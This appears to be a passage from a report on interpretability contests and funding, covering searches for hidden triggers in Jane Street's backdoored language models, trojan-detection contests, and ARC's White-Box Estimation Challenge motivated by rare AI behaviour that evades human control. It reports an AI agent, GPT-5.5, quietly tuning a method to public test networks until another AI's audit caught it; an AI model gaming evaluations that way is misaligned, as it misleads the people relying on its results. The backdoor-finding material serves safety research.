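*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes the attempt of an astrophysicist who could not afford to amplify the large models. On the last day of the contest, the astrophysicist instead subtracted the original weights from the modified ones, found the main directions of change, and listed the pieces of text that best matched them. In three early layers of one model, the lists featured the letter O and dots. Google's Gemini suggested the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid where each cell lives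 or dies depending on its neighbours. When given a grid of dots and Os, the model worked out the next position, while another of the three models only described the shape.

This approach requires an unmodified model for comparison. The two SaTML teams that found every secret trojan also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. An AI company can compare its own model before and after a round of training, but if an unwanted behaviour develops gradually during the original training, no clean version of the finished model exists. Contests with planted behaviours may therefore reward methods that can't find the behaviours a funder worries about most.

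### Scoring explanations of ordinary models

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task mostly avoided planted behaviours. In a shared task, researchers work on the same problem and present their methods at a workshop, usually for recognition instead of money. This one used the faithfulness scores and swapping tests of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (see "How an interpretability result can be checked"). Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, and one team submitted two for finding what activations represent. The submissions improved on the benchmark's original results in both parts, and the leaderboard stayed open for later work. But four teams is a very small field for a contest open to anyone.

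The 2026 AIMO Interpretability Challenge set a more practical task. Its name comes from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems that solve difficult maths problems. A model can get the right answer by a sound method or by a shortcut that fails when the numbers change. Entrants receive a maths problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. Their program must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions.

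*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned contest that would score entries by the share of correct predictions on about 240 cases, made from 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models. In early trials on one small model, a classifier that read the model's activations got 58% right and one that used signs of the model's uncertainty got 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even if all 240 cases were independent, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so luck could easily decide between two good entries. The rules also let entrants use information from outside the model, so the best entry might not be an interpretability method.

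The organisers expected 20–40 strong entries and were waiting for a sponsor to provide $500 for the winner of each of the two tracks. The maths contest itself offers $2.2 million this year and has attracted more than 4,000 teams, according to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* site. The prize money for building models that solve the problems was therefore 2,200 times the prize money for finding out which models solve them reliably. Entrants could also apply for up to 10,000 hours on powerful GPUs, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars to rent. Entries were due in October 2026, and the organisers scheduled a workshop on the results for December 11.

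### Fixed scores and juries

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a much larger contest in early 2022 for a problem that had no score. The problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, is how to get an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have information showing that the diamond is gone, but people who see only the video would reward it for saying the diamond is safe. Entrants had to propose a way to train the AI to tell the truth in such cases.

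The organisers judged each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a plausible situation in which an AI trained that way would still give the answer people expected. They received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, but the contest rewarded ideas that the organisers thought were new and worth developing. Outsiders had to trust their judgment, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that a proposal works.

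Martian, an AI company that works on interpretability, offered a $1 million prize for research on language models that write code. It chose these models because people can run a program, inspect its intermediate steps and test the result. Applications were due by February 1, 2026. The money could go to finished work or to promising research plans, so the prize was partly a grant programme. Martian said it would judge papers by how much progress they could make on four problems. It wanted explanations that apply beyond the cases studied, are useful in practice, cover the whole of a behaviour, and work on the largest models. It also wanted interpretability methods to compete with the best simple alternatives, which is a good safeguard against rewarding a method that only beats weak ones.

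But Martian gave no formula for weighing the four aims. If one paper fully explains a small model and another finds a partial but useful method for a large one, the judges have to decide which matters more. No announcement of winners had appeared by early December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the judges chose well or whether anyone has used the work.

Casper's challenges illustrate the main advantage of discretion. He had published the picture of the 1 as a hint, and it let one person find the labelling rule by experimenting with the network's inputs, without any mechanistic interpretability. A contest that scored only the rule would have paid that person for the digit network and rejected Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's work on the transformer, which Casper thought left little room for improvement. His decision to accept their work seems sensible, but it was easy to make with $750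 at stake. If the prize had been $10 million, anyone still searching for the program would have had good reason to complain that he had changed the rules.

Jane Street's hidden triggers show the danger of not having an answer key. In March 2026 Adam Kruger, an entrant with a full-time job outside AI research, published what he believed were solutions to all three large models. He had spent six weeks on them and recorded more than 5,000 tests. He reported that "Current date: October 2025" made one model obey requests it normally refused, while other months and years did not. Another participant congratulated him on completely solving the challenge.

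All three of his solutions were wrong, though a jury without an answer key might well have awarded him the prize. He concluded afterwards that the models' responses had just matched what his prompts suggested. He had seen the dots and Os in the weights of the Game of Life model but discarded them as noise.

Another entrant found repeatable effects unrelated to the planted triggers. In tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, adding "Hello." as a system instruction made one model write code that checked passwords insecurely, while "bananas" did not. Users of that model would want to know this, but it earned no credit under the answer key. The key was also imperfect, since the warm-up trigger often worked when a prompt merely mentioned pi.

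A large prize could combine the two ways of judging. Entrants could qualify by passing a fixed test on hidden cases, and a jury could then divide the money among them, perhaps reserving some for valuable findings that the test missed. The jury would still need to publish its reasons, so that entrants could challenge a bad decision before the money was paid.

### Who entered

Jane Street's puzzles are the clearest example of contests attracting newcomers. Alex was a student, Kruger worked in another field, and the astrophysicist was a self-described beginner with much the same background as the young physicists Yudkowsky hoped to attract. The puzzles suited outsiders because they had definite answers and required little knowledge of earlier research. The astrophysicist read many papers, found them mostly unhelpful, and went back to simple methods.

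This evidence comes from people who chose to write about their attempts, so it can't show how many of the 100 or so entrants were new to the field. It also doesn't show that the newcomers stayed, though the astrophysicist wanted to keep working on the unsolved models. Jane Street ends its account of Alex's solution by inviting readers to apply for a job. A trading firm's puzzles may therefore move talented people out of research and into finance, the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted.

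The SaTML entrants were already closer to the field. Besides the UNIST team, there were entrants from the University of Oxford, a software security group at Carnegie Mellon University, the interpretability start-up Leap Labs, and Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons. Two of the five teams used or adapted methods that Casper had helped develop, and Leap Labs adapted one of its own. The contest seems to have encouraged the teams to improve existing methods and test them on a common problem, which is useful but doesn't enlarge the field much.

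### The sums compared with a billion dollars

| Contest | Money | How the organisers judged it | Entrants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | $274,000 awarded | Jury looking for counterexamples | 197 proposals | 32 prizes, problem unsolved |
| Casper's small networks, 2023 | $1,500 to charity | Known rule, plus Casper's discretion | One winning pair, several others stuck | Both solved, one "with an asterisk" |
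| SaTML trojans, 2024 | $4,000, plus $4,000 for secret trojans | Score from 100 human judges, answer key for secret trojans | Five teams | New record, all secret trojans found |
| Jane Street's hand-built network, 2025 | Recruiting puzzle | Running the network on the answer | Unknown | Solved by several people |
| BlackboxNLP shared task, 2025 | Mainly recognition | Benchmark scores | Three teams on circuits, one on activations | Better scores in both halves |
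| Martian's prize, 2026 | $1 million, including grants | Jury | Unknown | No winners announced by early December |
| Jane Street's hidden triggers, 2026 | Sum unclear | Answer key | About 100 people | One of three large models solved |
| AIMO Interpretability Challenge, 2026 | $1,000 hoped for | Share of correct predictions | 20–40 strong entries expected | Results due in December |

The amounts in the table, excluding Jane Street's, total about $1.3 million. The Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge, covered in the next section, adds $150,000, for a total of just over $1.4 million. That is about a seven-hundredth of the billion dollars Yudkowsky suggested, and would fund one researcher at $300,000 a year for less than five years.

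The number of entrants doesn't rise consistently with the money either. Jane Street's hidden-trigger puzzle attracted about 100 people and the SaTML contest 14, but Jane Street is also famous, and outsiders could understand its problem. The contests are too few and too different to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of publicity.

The contests show that organisers can write interpretability problems with clear answers, and that capable people will spend weeks on them for little or no money. No interpretability contest so far has offered an individual anything close to $10 million, so the results can't show whether someone would leave a hedge fund job for a chance at that much.

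## A $150,000 contest to predict a network from its weights

The Alignment Research Center, which had run the diamond-in-the-vault contest, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that hosts AI contests. Entrants received a neural network's weights and had to predict the average value of each of its outputs over random inputs. They had too little computing power to measure those averages accurately by running the network. A program compared their predictions with the right answers, so no jury had to judge rival explanations.

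These networks were untrained and their weights were random numbers, so they did nothing useful and contained no hidden behaviour. The Alignment Research Center hopes that researchers can first learn to predict random networks from their weights, then work out how to adjust the methods after each step of training. The organisers also worried that, with trained networks, entrants could use a lot of computing power beforehand to fit a program that guesses the averages.

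### Why an average might matter for rare behaviour

The Alignment Research Center eventually wants to find out whether an AI would undermine human control in any unusual situations. Testing the AI on many inputs may not reveal these situations, because the AI might recognise the tests or the situations may be very rare. If an AI does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of including such an input. More generally, the center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out that N samples are almost useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N.

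If researchers could calculate the distribution of a network's output from its weights, they could estimate how often the output passes a dangerous level without seeing that happen. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tried this on random networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. Its estimates also change smoothly with the weights, so a developer might one day train a network to avoid an event too rare to occur in its training data. So far they have trained networks this way only in simple settings, such as training one network to copy a random network of a different width.

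The average is the easiest property of a distribution to calculate, so a method that gets it wrong is unlikely to be right about extreme values. But a method can get the average right and still provide no information about rare events, as ordinary sampling does.

Researchers call a method "mechanistic" here if it works from the weights without running the network on samples. The method doesn't have to reveal what any neuron represents. This is a much narrower kind of understanding than we get from a circuit, although it fits Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding as the ability to predict.

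### The first layer has an exact answer

Each neuron in the first layer starts from a weighted sum z of 256 inputs. The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so z is also normal, with mean 0 and a variance σ² equal to the sum of the squared weights. The organisers drew each weight with variance 2/256, which makes σ² close to 2. The neuron outputs max(z, 0), and the average of that is

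E[max(z, 0)] = ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π).

When σ² = 2, this is 0.564. Anyone with the weights can get the exact value for a particular neuron by squaring 256 numbers and adding the results.

Sampling does worse. The squared output averages σ²/2 = 1, so the output's variance is 1 − 0.564² = 0.68, and averaging N samples gives an expected squared error of 0.68/N. With 10,000 samples the typical error is about 0.008, and halving it takes four times as many samples.

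### Why later layers need approximations

A neuron in the second layer adds up outputs of the first, which are not normally distributed, since each is 0 half the time. They also vary together because they depend on the same inputs. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes max(a − b, 0), where a and b are two first-layer outputs. If a and b are always equal, the neuron always outputs 0. If they are independent, its average output is 0.40. The averages of a and b are the same in both cases, so a method must also track how they vary together.

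Even that isn't enough. For independent a and b, the difference a − b has mean 0 and variance 2 × 0.68 = 1.36. If we treat it as normal, the first-layer formula gives √1.36/√(2π) = 0.47, which is about 17% too high. The formula fails because a − b isn't normal, since it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time. A sum over 256 neurons is much closer to normal than a difference between two, so the error is much smaller, but it carries into every later layer's calculation.

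Wu and colleagues' method, cumulant propagation, corrects for part of this. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero. At each layer, the method calculates the cumulants up to some order K from those at the previous layer and drops most of the higher ones.

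A larger K is more accurate but takes more computation. The third-order cumulants of 256 neurons fill a table with 256³ entries (about 17 million). Wu and colleagues found a way to store this table in factored form, which saves a factor of about n, the width of the network. They proved that, for a fixed depth and under certain conditions, their method reaches a given accuracy n times faster than sampling. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

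Depth is its weakness. For a network with L layers, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, measured relative to the variance of the output, is at most

c × (L/n)^K,

where c depends only on K. With K = 3, going from 8 layers to 32 without changing the width multiplies this limit by 64. One entrant measured the decline, and jamesrahenry (2026), in *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports the result: the improvement from the third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. The organisers already knew that their methods broke down with depth, and they launched the contest to find better ones.

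### The scoring rule and the three rounds

For each network, entrants received a score of

squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the computing they used and B is the budget. A lower score is better. Using half the budget halves the score, but going below a tenth earns no further discount.

An early copy of AIcrowd's contest page gives the minimum multiplier as 0.5 instead of 0.1. It also lists a smaller budget than the one AIcrowd later reported for the warm-up, so it was probably out of date. Results from the prize rounds are consistent with 0.1. In Phase 1, *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier* reported a multiplier of 0.113, which would have been impossible with a minimum of 0.5. In Phase 2, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* stated the minimum as 0.1 and listed a method that used 2.35% of the budget but was scored as if it had used 10%.

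| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | from May 28 | June 18 to August 10 | August 18 to October 17 |
| Hidden layers × width | 8 × 256 | 32 × 256 | 16 × 1,024 |
| Depth divided by width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Budget per network, in arithmetic operations | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prizes for the best scores | none | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for the best idea | none | $10,000 | $20,000 |

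AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced score prizes of $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000, and the Phase 2 prizes were twice as large. AIcrowd extended Phase 1 beyond its original end date of July 31 (*Phase 1 update*).

In every round, the compute budget allowed about 65,000 runs of the network. The correct answers came from a far larger sample, about a billion runs per network in Phase 1. A plain sampler gets roughly the same score whether it uses the whole budget or a tenth of it, because halving the number of samples doubles the squared error and halves the compute.

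The scoring rule counted every entry as using at least a minimum amount of compute, which put formulas that used less at a disadvantage. After Phase 1, jamesrahenry compared a simple formula method with plain sampling at equal compute and found them about equally accurate on networks of that shape (a ratio of 1.04, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.38). But the formula used only as much compute as 512 runs of the network, less than 1% of the budget, and the scoring rule counted it as about 6,500 runs. A tie at equal compute therefore became a loss of more than tenfold on the leaderboard. AIcrowd reasonably set the minimum to keep inaccurate entries that used very little compute from dominating, but the minimum also helped decide which kind of method did well.

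### Sampling did best in Phase 1

The Alignment Research Center said it strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely. The organisers reported in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations on sampling. This was not true of the warm-up, where the leading entries apparently combined third-order cumulant propagation with small trained networks.

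The details come from entrants, most of whom used pseudonyms. The fullest account is by jamesrahenry, a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311 and read the other entrants' write-ups with an AI's help. His reviews cover only what people chose to publish, and the scores are from the public leaderboard, which doesn't decide the prizes.

Good sampling methods used the fact that the networks had no offsets, so doubling an input doubled every output. This let entrants account for the length of the inputs exactly and sample only their directions. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, replaced random directions with a set spread very evenly over the sphere and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Several other teams used similar sets with 66,048 directions. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, describes another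 entrant's proof that no fixed set of that size could do more than about 0.02% better. The proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that no direction has a negative weight.

Other entrants used the weights to save computation. Some neurons output 0 for almost every input, so a program can skip them. Others are positive for almost every input, which makes their part of the calculation linear and much easier. Entrants could then use most of their runs on the remaining neurons. The leading published methods were therefore white-box, but they used the weights to sample more efficiently, whereas the organisers had hoped to avoid sampling.

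The table gives scores in billionths for some published approaches and for the unpublished entry that finished first on the public board.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Covariance formula multiplied by 0.992 | 2,450 |
| Trained neural network that replaces part of the formula | 1,950 |
| Team Puffi's cumulant method | 1,650 |
| Cumulant method with fitted corrections | 997 |
| Plain sampling | 647 |
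| Evenly spread directions | 155 |
| Team Puffi's sampling method with a formula-based correction | 91 |
| First place after the final rescoring, method unpublished | 18 |

Small differences between these scores mean little, because AIcrowd made three changes in three weeks to how it counted compute. The gap between the formulas and the best samplers is much too large for those changes to explain. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes an entrant who replaced a formula with an improved sampler and scored 23 times better.

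An entrant called trim_qewas tested how much better the formulas could get by giving them correct intermediate values. With the true averages and covariances at every layer, a formula scored 55 billionths, good enough for about fifth place at the time. Adding the true third- and fourth-order cumulants of each neuron lowered the score to 8 billionths, better than the 18 billionths that led the public board after the final rescoring. Formulas of this kind could therefore have won Phase 1 with perfect intermediate values, contrary to jamesrahenry's conclusion in *predicting a network without running*, but nobody knew how to calculate those values within the budget.

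### Good scores without explanations

The 0.992 in the table shows how a score can improve without anyone understanding why. The covariance formula consistently overestimates the final outputs of these networks. In *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator*, pscamillo multiplied the formula's answer by about 0.992, which cut the squared error roughly threefold with essentially no extra compute. According to jamesrahenry, this constant worked as well as third-order cumulant propagation at that depth and used a five-hundredth of the compute. Other entrants arrived at nearly the same constant, but none could derive it. An organiser could reward this as either a useful discovery about random networks or a lucky adjustment.

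In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) built the trained network in the table, using about half a million random networks as training data. Pepper later found that the design's central component used 61% of the computing but had no noticeable effect on the predictions. Deleting it would have improved the score from 1,950 billionths to 1,500 billionths. So an entrant can submit a method that works and be wrong about why, much like the researchers in "When the checks pass and the explanation is wrong".

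The largest unexplained result was ednacob's first-place entry, whose squared error was about five times lower than that of the best methods using fixed directions. One possible explanation is unequal weighting. The fixed-direction methods divide the directions into 129 groups, get an estimate from each, and give every estimate equal weight. Using the true answers to choose unequal weights could remove 96% of the error. Most of this improvement remained when the weights were chosen using some of the outputs and tested on others, which would make the estimates about 5.5 times better. Without the true answers, the best guess at the weights removed only about 1% of the error.

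Perhaps ednacob found a legitimate way to choose the weights. jamesrahenry thinks so and calls this "the single most valuable unpublished fact in the field", but the only evidence is that the two improvements are about the same size. The leaderboard shows that the entry is accurate but not what method it used.

Most high scorers published nothing. jamesrahenry's first census cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than his own, almost all undocumented. A team could submit up to 50 times a day, so the 864 may include several from the same team. Publishing a good method during the contest would have helped rivals win the score prizes.

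The organisers partly solved this by requiring prizewinners to release their code under an open-source licence, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*. Anyone who refuses forfeits the prize to the next team. But the rule applies only to winners, and code that an AI has optimised heavily may be nearly as hard to understand as the network it analyses.

### Cheating and mistakes in the count

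For part of Phase 1, two entries led with scores of about 0.1 billionths and 1.5 billionths. The first was almost a thousand times better than the best published method. Other entrants had reviewed the known techniques and concluded that none could be so accurate. Both entries disappeared when AIcrowd recalculated the public board, while nearly every other score stayed the same. The mystery was "removed, not explained", as jamesrahenry put it, and it remains unclear whether whoever submitted them cheated, exploited a mistake in the software or did something else.

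marius_binner, in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, pointed out another suspicious entry. It used exactly the same amount of computing on each private test network and different amounts on the public ones, as if it treated networks it recognised differently. AIcrowd replied that every submission ran on 50 public and 50 private networks, and that neither set would decide the prizes. After each phase, the organisers would run up to two submissions per team on new networks that nobody had seen.

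This is a strong defence against memorised answers. It also protects the contest from an unlucky choice of test networks. One entrant compared the 50 public networks with a larger collection and found the public ones unusually easy. A random selection would be that easy only about once in 500 times.

New networks don't help if the software measures computing incorrectly. An entrant called mliston found that the software counted multiplications but not additions for one unusual matrix operation, which roughly doubled the usable computing budget. He used this to reach eleventh place, then told the organisers and everyone else that the score was invalid. Another entrant had checked the standard operations and found no such mistakes, because this one affected only very large cases.

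Another weak point was that entrants could do some calculations outside the official counter, for a penalty based on how long they took. AIcrowd warned that it had meant this for small housekeeping tasks and would increase the penalty if people used it to get extra computing. Other entrants used legitimate shortcuts that raised their scores without improving anyone's understanding of neural networks. One was Strassen's method, which multiplies large matrices with fewer multiplications than the standard method.

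A contest to explain an AI would face more of these problems as the prize grew. Although each output in this contest had one correct number, the organisers still had to patch their software repeatedly. They offered awards of $500 to $5,000 for community contributions, including feedback on the software.

### AI agents as contestants

The organisers encouraged entrants to use language models and said they were holding the contest partly to see how well this worked. AI agents are good at trying many changes to a program and keeping those that improve a score, as Wen and colleagues also found in their experiment.

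The write-ups suggest that AI agents did much of the work. In *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, Claude proposed the experiments, wrote the code and drafted the documents, while a person directed the research and reviewed the results. Pepper lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. Andrei Bulzan, who submitted an 82-page report, said he had used billions of tokens and hadn't edited any code himself. Another entrant, bgrubbs1984, left most of the work to agents and later described himself as "kind of worthless this phase 1".

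Agents make entering easier, so a prize of a given size should attract more people, but those people may try similar things. Two teams independently built the same set of 66,048 directions early on, and jamesrahenry took this as a sign that they had found a natural structure. Bulzan suggested that entrants might have converged because they were using similar AI models. If he is right, agreement between teams is weaker evidence of a natural structure than it seems, and the 311 entrants may have explored far fewer ideas than 311 people working alone would have. In the TopCoder study, a large crowd helped mainly because somebody might approach the problem in an unusual way.

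Agents also cheated without being told to. An entrant called violeta reported that GPT-5.5 had adjusted a method to fit the public test networks. A second AI's audit caught this, and violeta then stopped the agents from generating their own test cases. The private networks would have exposed the problem eventually, but a less careful entrant could have spent weeks on a method that worked only on the 50 public ones.

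### A separate prize for ideas

The organisers had expected that the entry with the best score might not have the best idea, so they set aside a fifth of the announced prize money, $30,000 over the two phases, for "algorithmic contributions". The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) promised these prizes to the method that most improves understanding of how to predict random networks from their weights.

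The judges planned to read the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries first and look for the one whose new mechanistic ideas had improved performance most. They were less interested in heavy sampling, carefully tuned constants and opaque code written by AI. Entrants had to say how much of the work AI had done and label any explanations they hadn't checked. The judges might stop reading if they found doubtful claims presented as fact.

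Team Puffi's entries show how far the two goals had diverged. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* presents a mechanistic method for the ideas prize and a separate method that might win on score. The second scored about 18 times better, but the first may be more useful to the organisers. The mechanistic method estimates the fourth-order cumulants from a few patterns in the covariances, using mathematics from cosmology. In the team's own tests at 32 layers, its squared error was 77% lower than the third-order method's and 48% lower than the fourth-order method's, which needed about 200 times as much computing.

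This is close to what Yudkowsky hoped physicists would bring to interpretability. A prize based only on scores would have awarded it nothing, because it did worse than plain sampling. But the ideas prize brings back the problem of discretion, because the judges will decide whether a contribution is mechanistic, and the Alignment Research Center would like entrants to improve an approach it developed.

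### Phase 2 favoured the formulas

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, which cut the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. They said they wanted to make cumulant methods more competitive. If their errors follow Wu and colleagues' conjectured limit with K = 3, the change reduces them by a factor of 8³, or 512. Plain sampling gains nothing comparable, because the budget still allowed only about 65,000 runs.

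They also banned any calculation outside the official counter, including in compiled code or extra processes, and lowered each team's daily limit from 50 submissions to 10. Automated checks screened for violations, and people reviewed the cases the checks left unresolved.

The change apparently reversed the Phase 1 result. The best evidence is a long post from September by 504aldo, who was then in about tenth place. Plain sampling scored about 1,200 billionths on the new networks, while 504aldo's cumulant method scored 5.4, over 200 times better. The leaders scored about 2.7 and had not published their methods, but 504aldo thought they were using something different.

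504aldo began with Wu and colleagues' third-order method, which would have needed 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget, and cut the computation it needed to a quarter of the budget. In the process, 504aldo discovered that most of the fourth-order information the method needed at each layer was roughly a fixed multiple of the covariances. Using this nearly halved the squared error without extra computation, although 504aldo did not know why it worked.

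After that, accuracy hardly changed. The score improved from 10.6 to 5.4 almost entirely because 504aldo did the same calculation with less compute, partly by using Strassen's method. Someone looking only at the leaderboard would see steady progress but couldn't tell which improvements came from learning something about networks.

Publishing the code had mixed results. Another participant counted 13 exact copies submitted from other accounts. One entrant changed a single setting in the code that controls Strassen's method and rose 14 places with a score 3.5% better. Publication also led another team to test the claim about fourth-order information on its own method, and it found that the pattern faded in deeper layers. 504aldo replied that the two methods measured different quantities, but admitted mislabelling the result and corrected the documentation.

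### The missing results

AIcrowd originally planned to announce the winners on October 1. After it extended the contest, an entrant asking about payments in the official forum gave the date as November 15. By early December 2026, the organisers had not published final results for either phase or their promised report on the leaderboard and the methods used. They had tentatively scheduled a workshop for December 11 and 12. Some leading entries could still fail on the new networks, and nobody else knows which ideas the organisers found most useful.

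### What the money bought

The organisers already knew that cumulant methods work well on wide, shallow networks and badly on deep ones. They learned that at 32 layers, entrants who improved sampling made much more progress than those who improved the formulas. They also got a nearly optimal set of directions for sampling, a version of their own third-order method that needs much less compute, and two new ways of approximating fourth-order cumulants. jamesrahenry mapped the depth at which formulas stop outperforming plain sampling with the same compute. It increased from below 24 layers at a width of 64 to at least 48 layers at a width of 1,024. These results are useful, though most are based on entrants' own reports.

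The main problem remains unsolved in public. No published method predicts deep random networks well without sampling. Nobody has yet adapted these methods to trained networks, which is where the Alignment Research Center would need them. The formulas became competitive in Phase 2 because the contest used networks on which they work better.

The announced prizes came to $150,000, enough to pay one researcher for six months at the $300,000 a year assumed earlier. Few researchers would produce this much in six months, so the contest looks like good value for the funder, but the total cost was higher. If the 311 entrants in Phase 1 spent only ten hours each, at about $150 an hour, their time was worth roughly $470,000, not counting Phase 2, the AI subscriptions or the organisers' work on the software. Much of that effort went into things the organisers didn't especially want, such as faster matrix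 multiplication.

The greatest weakness is that the score measured averages, while the organisers care about rare events. The 66,048 evenly spread directions estimate an average very well, but like random samples, they would probably miss something that happens once in a billion inputs.

A future contest could ask for the probability that an output exceeds a very high threshold. Suppose the true probability is one in ten million. The organisers could run the network a billion times, see about 100 such cases, and estimate the probability to within about 10%. An entrant limited to 65,000 random runs would have less than a 1% chance of seeing even one. Sampling methods that search for extreme outputs might still compete, but spreading samples evenly would no longer be enough.

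## Money without prizes: grants, laboratory teams and start-ups

Most of the money for interpretability has come through contracts, grants and salaries rather than prizes. All the interpretability contests held so far have offered about $1.4 million in total. Charles River Analytics, an American research company, had a single four-year contract worth close to $8 million to make AI systems explain their decisions. The contract came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which also paid eleven other teams.

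### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) invited proposals that August, and the teams worked from May 2017 until 2021. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for the programme in the 2017 budget year. The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. These figures total about $73 million before the final year, enough for roughly 245 person-years at the $300,000 a year assumed earlier.

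*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the goal as AI whose decisions end users can understand and appropriately trust. DARPA had in mind users such as an intelligence analyst who gets a recommendation from a computer, or a soldier who has to decide how far to rely on a self-driving vehicle. This goal is closer to what Batson calls explainability than to a physical accounting of the network. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's second manager, lists three strategies. Teams could use simpler kinds of model, change neural networks so that they learned more explainable features, or experiment on an opaque model without looking inside it and fit a simple approximation to it.

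The teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people, most of whom worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. According to Turek, people preferred an AI that explained itself, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, but the effort of reading them could make people do worse.

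Some of the results resemble later interpretability work. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare chose example scans to teach radiologists how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than whether the patient had the condition. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding planted triggers in image classifiers, and in September 2020 a person using it did better than the automated systems of the time. Casper's SaTML contest offered $8,000 for a similar problem four years later.

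DARPA originally planned to compare all the teams on common test problems. It dropped the plan because the teams' work differed so much, and the evaluators instead scored how well each team had designed its user studies. The change was probably sensible, and a contest with published rules could not have made it so easily. But it left no common measure of which approach had worked best. A team at Oregon State University compared four combinations of explanations in one study and found no clear winner. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, another team's account of its lessons, reports that many agents that seemed to perform very well were too brittle for anyone to explain usefully.

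DARPA also paid for some failures. In 2018 it planned for the psychology team to deliver a computational model of explanation in 2019 that would predict how well the other teams' explanations worked. By 2021 the programme's managers had concluded that this was too ambitious. The team produced a descriptive account instead, and the evaluators used it to design better user studies. If DARPA had offered an inducement prize for the computational model, the team would have gone unpaid for several years of work, and the evaluators might never have had the descriptive account.

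The managers judged that the programme had stimulated research well beyond its own teams. They were assessing their own work, and their sense of where the field was going was imperfect, since they said in the same article that the AI apocalypse had faded into "a distant curiosity". One example that supports their judgement is the programme's funding of work on network dissection, a method that looks for neurons responding to recognisable things such as trees or lamps. David Bau, who helped to invent the method as a doctoral student, later worked on the Eiffel Tower edit that Yudkowsky ruled out of his forecasting question. He now runs the lab at Northeastern University that sets the monthly interpretability puzzles. However, Bau and his colleagues had posted their first paper on the method in April 2017, a month before the programme's work began, so DARPA helped a line of research that had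 already started.

### Calls for proposals since 2024

Bau also leads the next large public project. In May 2024 Northeastern University (2024) announced a $9 million award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, for the National Deep Inference Fabric. The project is meant to let researchers run experiments on large language models and see their internal computations, which NSF said universities could not then do. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* explains that the computing comes from DeltaAI, a cluster at the University of Illinois. NSF was paying for an instrument, much as it pays for telescopes. A prize for discoveries seems unlikely to have produced one, since whoever built it would mostly have helped rivals.

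In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made a much broader offer with its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which covered technical AI safety as a whole. The funder planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months across 21 research areas, and applicants began with a 300-word summary. Grants could range from credits for using a commercial model to seed money for a new organisation. The text that Narayanan (2025) forwarded to an Auburn University mailing list invited people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply.

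Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, describes interpretability and the monitoring of activations as one of the call's five clusters. If Open Philanthropy had split the money equally among the 21 areas, each would have received about $1.9 million, more than all the contests combined. Another cluster included estimating how often a model misbehaves when misbehaviour is too rare to observe. The same problem motivated the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which opened a year later, so a researcher who did not want to risk winning nothing in that contest could have applied for a grant to do similar work.

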